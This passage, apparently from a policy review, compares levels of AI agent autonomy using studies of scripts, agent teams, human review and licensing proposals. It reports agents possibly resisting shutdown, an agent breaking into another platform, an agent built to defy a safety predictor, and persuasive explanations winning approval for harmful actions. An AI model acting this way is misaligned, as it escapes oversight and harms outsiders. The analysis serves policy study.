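| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The script's errors came from a fault that the researchers then fixed. The agent's were harder to explain, since it missed five reports in the first week and none in the second. (Schulz and colleagues also report that both systems downloaded every expected report for every patient, which can't be right if the agent missed five.)

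The main argument for an agent is that it can cope when a website changes, while a script breaks. The study didn't test this because the laboratory's website didn't change, but this difference could easily determine which is the better choice. For the clinic's 71 reports, the script saves about $11 in total, far less than a programmer would charge for one repair. A hospital group that downloads 100,000 reports a year would save about $16,000, enough to pay for many repairs.

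Agents can also clearly outperform scripts. *NeuroPilot* (2026) describes an agent that sorts and converts brain scans from research studies. When the developers replaced it with fixed rules and changed nothing else, accuracy in classifying 2,732 series of images fell from 96.3% to 86.4%. One rule threw out an entire study's scans because of a tag in their files. Both versions reported that they had successfully converted all 1,600 subjects' scans, but the agent produced valid files for 94.9% of them and the rules for 86.6%.

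This is good evidence that classifying the scans requires something more flexible than keyword rules. It is weaker evidence for autonomy, because the agent was compared with rules that used no language model. A pipeline that used the model to classify each series and then followed fixed steps might have done as well as the agent.

### Several agents against one

Developers sometimes use a team of agents that split up a task, debate the answer or check each other's work. This checking can replace human review. But five agents use the model at least five times as much as one does, so a fair comparison has to let the single agent use it as much as the team does. A simple way is to ask the single agent the same question several times and take the most common answer.

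In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of agent teams. In one of them, a single attempt got 67.0% of answers right on average, and five agents that debated got 71.5%. A vote among the five agents' opening answers, before any debate, got 74.7%, so the debate took extra computation and lowered the score by about three percentage points. Across the nine studies, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than a single agent that could sample repeatedly or had a matched budget. In 53 of the 123 results where a team had beaten a single attempt, the team's advantage disappeared under this fairer comparison.

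The audit includes a simple model of why debate can backfire. In each round, some agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and some with the right answer are talked out of it. If those two chances stay constant, debate helps only while the agents' accuracy is below

break-even accuracy = chance of correcting a wrong answer ÷ (chance of correcting a wrong answer + chance of spoiling a right one).

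The more accurate agents already are, the less discussion helps them, because they have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Agents that start at 60% accuracy gain 12 percentage points from corrections and lose 6 from spoiled answers, while agents that start at 90% gain 3 and lose 9. The break-even point is 75%.

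*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets. Adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could do more than 45% of a task correctly. The kind of task mattered even more. In financial analysis, where the work divides easily into parts, the best team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In planning, where each step depends on the last, the worst team scored 70.0% lower than a single agent. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinating agent checked the work.

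In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) set equal limits on how much text single agents and teams of agents could generate while reasoning. Single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team scored 1.5 points higher than one agent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team and the single agent tied when the team got two to three times the computing power.

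By contrast, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that on the MMLU-Pro test, debate gained 1.3 points over repeated sampling with similar compute, and a "mixture of agents", which combines answers from several models, gained 2.7. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, on the same test with a different model, found that debate lost 1.5 points. The mixture's gain may come partly from using different models, and if so, it should be compared with a plain vote among those models. Differences this small won't matter to most buyers. The gains and losses in Kim and colleagues' experiments are large enough to matter, and they depend on the task, so no one should accept a general claim that teams of agents work better.

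### Agents against assistants

Programmers can use AI as an assistant, which suggests code for them to run and correct, or as an agent, which edits files and runs the code itself. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students try both in random order, with 40 minutes for each. The assistant was GitHub Copilot, which all the students already used regularly. The agent was OpenHands, and none of them had used an agent before.

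With the agent, 60% of the students completed their task correctly, compared with 25% using Copilot. Those who succeeded spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot. Including the time the agent spent working, the agent sessions took 27.9 minutes, so the agent saved students time only if they could do something else while it worked.

The times are rough because they come from about 12 successes with the agent and five with Copilot. Students could choose among several models in Copilot but had only one in OpenHands, so the comparison doesn't quite isolate autonomy. Three of the four researchers also list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. But the students' experience with Copilot should have put the agent at a disadvantage. A gain of 35 percentage points is large for such a small study, and the agent probably does outperform Copilot,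 though the size of its advantage is less certain.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone. With feedback from a student, an agent solved more than half of them. Some of that might be luck, since an agent that fails once may succeed on another try, but the student very likely helped. The best design in this study was therefore an agent with a person in charge of it, which doesn't support removing the programmer.

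The students were less enthusiastic than one might expect from their results. Just over half said they understood Copilot's output better, and many would still choose Copilot in future. One complained of getting ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. If programmers don't understand the code they accept, problems will appear months later, when somebody has to change it.

### What counts as more output

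A 90-minute study can't measure that burden, so researchers have turned to company records and public code. Lines of code and proposed changes are easy to count there, but they are surrogate endpoints, like tumour shrinkage in cancer trials, because users benefit only when working software reaches them.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Perhaps each release contained more, or testing and deciding what to build took as long as ever. A manager who judged an AI tool by coding activity could overestimate its effect on releases sixfold.

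*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality. However, an unchanged share of twice as many changes means twice as many reversals, and developers told to double their output can split the same work into smaller changes. Both studies show what happened when programmers used AI, but not whether more autonomous AI leads to more working software. To learn that, a company would have to give some teams agents and others assistants, and count what each team's customers end up using.

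### AI alone against AI with a person

A company that has adopted agents still has to decide whether people should check the agents' work. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers from 448 developers at Microsoft. Most accepted AI that produces work under their oversight. They were more reluctant to delegate work for which they felt accountable, and more willing to let AI make the decisions when a task was demanding. That last finding is a little worrying, because mistakes in demanding tasks may also be hard to spot. The survey covers developers' preferences and doesn't show whether they are good at reviewing work.

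*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to go better. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. These experiments date from before agents were common, and in many of them the AI only gave advice.

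The break-even formula for debating agents also applies to human reviewers. If a reviewer corrects half of an agent's mistakes but spoils 4% of its correct work, the break-even accuracy is 0.50 ÷ 0.54, or about 93%.

| Agent's accuracy | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 | Correct results spoiled per 1,000 | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 32 | 68 more correct |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 14 more correct |
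| 95% | 25 | 38 | 13 fewer correct |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. A company that introduced review when its agent was 80% accurate, and never tested the review again, could end up paying for a step that makes the results worse.

Review may still be worth keeping at 95%, because the table gives every mistake the same weight. If the 25 mistakes the reviewer corrects include a deleted customer database, and the 38 spoiled results are clumsy sentences, the review is well worth having. A reviewer who looks only at deletions and payments would catch most of the serious harm and have far fewer chances to spoil good work. Even this kind of review needs testing, because an agent's confident, polished explanations can persuade people to approve harmful actions, a risk on OWASP's list.

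A company can compare an agent's work with and without human review by sending a random share of it to a reviewer, letting the rest go ahead, and having someone else judge the results without knowing which work was reviewed.

### Results that age within a year

All of these comparisons go out of date quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3%. If a year-long trial had begun with the best agent of October 2025, buyers could have had a far more capable one by the time the results came out.

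The higher score doesn't show that these agents should work unsupervised. A better model also writes better pipelines and makes a better assistant, so the performance gap between levels of autonomy could grow, shrink or stay the same. Some evidence suggests that comparisons stay valid longer than scores. Kim and colleagues found that the team structures they preferred for each task stayed much the same on newer models not used in their analysis.

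Comparisons that don't involve people are also cheap to repeat. At the prices Kumar and colleagues paid, running 100 examples of each of their 19 tasks through both the pipeline and the agent would cost about $45. A more expensive model might raise the cost to several hundred dollars, which is still little enough to spend each time a supplier releases a new model.

Trials with people are harder to repeat, but they can produce measurements that stay useful after the agent changes. A finding that review improved an agent's results by 14 per 1,000 is obsolete once the agent improves. If researchers also record how often reviewers corrected mistakes and how often they spoiled good work, a company can put the new agent's accuracy into the formula and roughly estimate whether review still helps. It would then need a short trial to check the estimate, because a better agent's mistakes are probably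 harder to notice, and reviewers who rarely find one may stop looking.

Some effects take a year to appear however fast the models change, such as programmers losing the skill to review code or software becoming difficult to maintain. To measure these, a company could keep the comparison running and update both groups whenever a new model arrives. The trial would compare two levels of autonomy, so it wouldn't lapse with the next update as an approval tied to one version would. If agents handle 1,000 tasks a day, the company could send 50 of them, chosen at random, through the old approval step. After a month it would have 1,500 supervised results to compare with 1,500 unsupervised ones. With error rates of around 5%, it could measure the difference to within about 1.5 percentage points.

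## General-purpose agents: proposals to withhold or license full autonomy

A company can run that kind of comparison when its agents do one type of work, but a general-purpose agent might book flights and then rewrite a database. Its mistakes can also hurt people who never agreed to use it. Some researchers therefore want to rule out full autonomy, and others want a regulator to license it.

### Arguments for never building fully autonomous agents

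In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model produces text that has no influence on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, its output determines which path the program takes, which tool it uses, and whether it continues. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

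Mitchell and colleagues examine how handing over control to AI agents affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. At the lowest level of autonomy, a factual error produces a wrong sentence. In the middle it leads to a wrong choice of tool, and near the top to a chain of wrong actions. Security changes more abruptly, because developers who write the code can block an agent from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can open a breach nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that systems with some human control have a better balance of risk and benefit, and they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy.

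The paper compares levels of autonomy and calls for a ban on full autonomy. Its comparison is purely qualitative, drawing on benefits and harms found in product descriptions, surveys and research papers. It does not measure how any agent performed with and without supervision. Some of the benefits it lists, including efficiency, can grow with autonomy, so "no clear benefit" presumably means none that outweighs the harm. A developer who thinks an agent would do better without supervision could never show it, because the ban applies before anyone builds the agent.

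Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reject any time limit on their ban because they think some of their 12 arguments will always hold. But they define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes and runs programs to fix a bug its user reported could count as fully autonomous under the first definition but clearly not under the second. A legislator would have to choose between them, and the first might cover products that programmers already use every day.

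### Human–agent teams first

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that people and agents should work as teams at this stage of the technology. Their formula for the value of any such arrangement is close to net benefit in HTA:

utility = (value of a success × success rate) − cost of people's time − cost of errors

The best amount of human involvement is whatever makes this figure largest. In the invented example below, each success is worth £10.

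| Arrangement | Success rate | People's time | Errors | Utility per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent, alone | 90% | £0 | £1.00 | £8.00 |
| Current agent, person approves | 97% | £1.00 | £0.20 | £8.50 |
| Better agent, alone | 96% | £0 | £0.40 | £9.20 |
| Better agent, person approves | 98% | £1.00 | £0.15 | £8.65 |

Human approval is worth requiring for the current agent but not for the better one. Zou and colleagues accept this, and expect the best level of human involvement to fall as AI improves. They propose comparing autonomy with human involvement, and the result could favor autonomy.

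However, they conclude that teams are better for now without putting values into their formula. They admit that evaluations rarely record how much time and effort people put in, so one of the formula's inputs is usually missing. The 106 pooled experiments described earlier showed that a team can do worse than the AI alone, so a presumption in favour of teams needs testing as much as one in favour of autonomy.

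### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that humans could permanently lose control of AI agents. Developers often train an agent by rewarding it for reaching goals, but they may describe the goal badly, or the agent may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour afterwards. Whatever its goal, an agent is more likely to reach it if nobody switches it off, so a capable agent could resist shutdown. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is, but Bengio and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle applies when a risk is extreme and its likelihood unknown.

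"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes an alternative to general-purpose agents called Scientist AI, which has no goals in the world. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another answers questions by estimating how probable a statement is, given those theories. Scientists could use it to choose experiments, and companies could use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the probability of harm is too high. A simple rule could also weigh the size of the harm by blocking any action whose expected loss exceeds its gain. If an action would gain £50 but carries a 0.1% chance of a £100,000 loss, the expected loss is £100, so the rule would block it.

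A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), gives a formal argument that such a system can predict what agents will do without choosing its answers to achieve a goal. The guarantee covers only the predictor, and somebody could still build it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that this would be easy, because a user could repeatedly ask what to do next to reach some goal, do it and report what happened.

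"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (2025) proposes that developers make superintelligent agents safe by design or not build them. This is a safety condition, but the paper also makes a comparative argument that people can have many of AI's benefits without agents. If a non-agentic system would have suggested the same experiments, an agent that discovers a drug deserves credit only for what it added, such as running them faster. Measuring that difference would require a Scientist AI, the paper's proposed non-agentic system, about as capable as the agent, but the paper presents only a research plan for one.

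### The reply that agents will win

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tool AIs, the safer alternative to agents, won't stay competitive. A tool AI gives information and leaves the action to people. The standard example, from the writer Holden Karnofsky, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and lets the driver pick one.

The first part of the argument is economic. When one step in a process can't get faster, it limits the whole:

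greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time taken by that step

If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of decisions. Human involvement can also start to make decisions worse as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, their mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

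The second part is that an agent should learn more from the same resources, because it can choose which data to study, run its own experiments and spend more computation on hard questions. The essay also argues that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always refrain from acting and just give advice.

That last step assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. In the comparison by Kumar and colleagues, a fixed pipeline beat an agent that used the same model and tools, so real agents don't always manage it. The argument also covers only success at the task, not harm to others. The economic point is stronger, and other writers share it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that high capability is possible without agency, but expects that pressure to cut human oversight will favour autonomy anyway. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone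 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective makes it behave more like an agent, whether or not its engineers want that. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool AI can find may be for its owner to use the AI as an agent, because the AI is the owner's most capable resource.

If this is right, companies that voluntarily withhold full autonomy will lose customers, and only a rule that also binds their competitors could keep the less autonomous option in use. The essay also says that law and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. The essay's argument is a much weaker objection to a comparative test than to a ban. An agent that is far more useful than a tool should pass such a test easily, unless its success depends on imposing harm or expense on others.

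### Licensing on the model of aircraft and drugs

Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the process US regulators use for new aircraft. A developer that planned to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would need permission to start, partly so the regulator could check its protection against theft. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment for each one. A model that passed would get a licence with conditions, and the regulator could later order a recall.

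The licence proposed in *Certified Safe* depends only on showing that the model is safe, though a footnote acknowledges that drug makers also have to show that their products work. American drug law began the same way. In 1937 a medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety. It added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, but has never required companies to prove that a new drug is better than existing treatments.

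Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a book on the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell examined the drug model in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?*. *Certified Safe* cites them for the point that AI's risks are too new for anyone to list every requirement a model should meet. Even with such a list, an agency that closely copied the FDA would assess whether an agent was safe and effective, and an agent could be both while a supervised version did better.

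Safety tests also have a mathematical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no program can correctly predict, for every possible agent, whether it is safe. For any such program, the proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself, then makes a dangerous request if the prediction is "safe" and only harmless requests if it is "unsafe". Real agents are rarely built to defy a prediction, and a regulator can still restrict what they can access. The result matters less for a comparative trial, which only estimates how often two versions of one agent go wrong at a particular job.

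### Certificates that cap autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's autonomy. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it never acts above a stated level, and an outside body would test that claim. Each certificate would cover one set of tools and one setting, so a developer who added a tool that can edit a database would have to apply again.

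To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help. If it fell short of a target score, they would let a person approve its actions, then give advice, and so on until it passed. Suppose the target is 90% and the agent scores 91% alone. The testers would stop there and class it as fully autonomous, even if approval would have raised the score to 97%. Testing it again with a person approving its actions would let them compare the two levels. Feng and colleagues suggest that full autonomy may be justified where human involvement demonstrably makes results worse, or where the agent runs in a sealed environment, but the certificate doesn't require either condition to be met.

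*Soei* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for coding agents, requiring more evidence at each level of autonomy. An agent that only suggests code needs no evidence, while one that releases software unattended needs signed records of how it produced each piece. The agent automatically loses that permission if its performance slips, for example after a model upgrade, which is a good way to handle evidence decay. But these thresholds are also fixed, so an agent can pass one without anyone learning whether the extra autonomy is worth having.

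### What current laws and pledges require

The EU's AI Act sets some of the strictest requirements that AI systems must meet before use. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), agents that make consequential decisions in hiring, credit or health care need a conformity assessment, logging and human oversight. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must also test them against attacks and report incidents. The Act requires oversight for high-risk uses whether or not that oversight improves results, and it doesn't require evidence that an agent does better than a less autonomous alternative.

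Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU AI Act, written before agents were common, fits them poorly. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a medical AI in an Indian clinic may order a confirmatory test without human involvement, which complies with Indian device rules and would comply with the EU's. A hospital assistant that went from drafting orders to sending them might therefore satisfy both sets of rules even if no one had checked whether patients did better.

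In the United States, state laws focus on disclosure. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), reports that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to prove that an agent is better than the alternatives.

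The US federal government has ruled out compulsory licensing of new models, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Instead, six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised checks on safety and management through internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. They are to hire the auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The White House is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,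 Safety Promises*.

The government reviews frontier models under a separate voluntary framework. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework because outsiders could not see what the reviewers were asking.

### No single use to assess

None of these schemes requires evidence of comparative benefit, and HTA's method may not transfer to general-purpose agents. Such an agent has thousands of uses, and its owner may find new ones at any time, so an assessor can't define a single scope for it.

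The best reply is to assess an agent's permissions instead. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certifying agents task by task, so that permission to compare products would not include permission to pay for them. Its standard gets stricter when an agent moves from handling information to taking action, and stricter again when the action is irreversible, expensive or could harm others. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) finds two combinations of autonomy and tool access that are workable even under strict rules. An agent that can only read records may run almost unsupervised, while one with powerful tools whose effects can't be undone should wait for a person's instructions.

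*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats an agent's capability as only one consideration in deciding how much autonomy to allow it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) argues that the usual benchmarks mix up intelligence and agency, so a regulator can't tell from a high score which of the two to limit.

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private email and post on the web can publish the email. Ten permissions can be combined in about 1,000 ways, far too many to test. An assessor could instead test the few sets that most companies use, and require a new assessment when someone adds a permission that lets money or private information leave the company.

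### Harm to people outside the deal

An agent's owner may get the benefit while a stranger bears the harm, whereas with most drugs the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit. According to the evaluator METR, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face is the AI-sharing platform where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote their paper.

A buyer's own trial would probably leave out losses to outsiders. Suppose removing human approval saves a company £8 a task, but one task in 1,000 then costs an outsider £10,000. The harm averages £10 a task, so the overall result is a loss of £2 a task even though the company gains £8. An assessor can correct this by counting costs to everyone, and a law that made the company pay for the damage would give the company a reason to count them too.

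Even then, a large enough saving for the company would outweigh the stranger's loss in the total. Unlike patients in a drug trial, the stranger has not consented to any risk. A separate rule that outsiders must be no worse off than under the supervised version seems fair, though it would be hard to check whether the rule is met when the harms are very rare.

### Rare and extreme losses

Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by cross-checking different warning systems. A cost study covering only ordinary days would have included the expense of employing those people but not the benefit of catching such an error.

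A trial's average result can hide this kind of risk because the trial will almost never include the disaster. Suppose an agent is worth £10 million a year to a company, compared with using no AI, but could cause a disaster costing £1 billion. On average, it is worth using if the chance of disaster is below 1% a year. Showing that the chance is this low with 95% confidence would take about 300 years of operation without a disaster. Running 300 copies for one year would be enough only if they failed independently, but copies of the same model share the same flaws.

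Comparing full autonomy with a supervised version helps more than running a longer trial. If the supervised version would be worth £9.5 million and couldn't cause the disaster, full autonomy adds only £0.5 million, and the highest acceptable chance of disaster falls from 1% to 0.05%. If supervision only halved the chance of disaster, the limit would be 0.1%. People who disagree widely about the danger might still agree that an extra £0.5 million doesn't justify the risk.

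Net benefit reasoning fails when the possible loss is human extinction. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from creating superintelligence above 10%. No trial could confirm or refute that estimate in time, so the result of any net benefit calculation would depend on the probability the analyst assumed. A safety licence, or a limit on what agents can access, is better suited to these cases and should come before any comparison, as licensing does in health care.

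### Use inside the developer

Neither a purchasing rule nor a licence to sell would cover a developer's use of its own agent, because nothing is bought or sold. *Certified Safe* lists covert internal use among the hardest enforcement problems. It recommends involving regulators before training starts, tracking computing power better, and strengthening protection for whistleblowers.

The auditors that the six companies have promised to hire could fill part of this gap. They could ask what each internal agent may do without approval, and whether the company has compared the agent's performance with and without supervision. The company's logs probably contain most of the data.

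A trial of an unsupervised agent exposes outsiders to the agent before anyone knows the result. The developer should start the agent in a sealed environment with few permissions and grant more as evidence comes in, much as robotaxi companies started with small fleets. Because containment can fail, the first trials should also leave out the most dangerous abilities.

### Rivalry between firms and states

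A company that still requires human approval after its rivals stop pays for safety that benefits everyone, and it may go out of business. Countries have the same problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict licensing could drive AI development to places without it, and *Certified Safe* accepts that regulation must not cause the United States and its allies to lose their lead.

If a country regulated the use of agents rather than their development, developers would have little reason to move abroad. NICE assesses any drug that a company wants to sell to the NHS, wherever the company has its laboratories. A country could likewise decide what agents may do without approval in its hospitals and banks, and apply the same requirements to foreign and domestic suppliers. Its banks might still lose business to less cautious banks abroad.

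Such a rule would not bind armies, or a government that wants the most powerful agents for itself. Bengio and colleagues think that only global coordination can solve this, and that countries would coordinate more easily if they could get most of AI's benefits safely. If agents were worth 100 to a country and the best non-agentic system were worth 30, the country would lose 70 by signing a treaty against agents, but only 10 if the non-agentic system were worth 90. Governments therefore have a reason to fund research on less autonomous systems even if they expect agents to outsell them.
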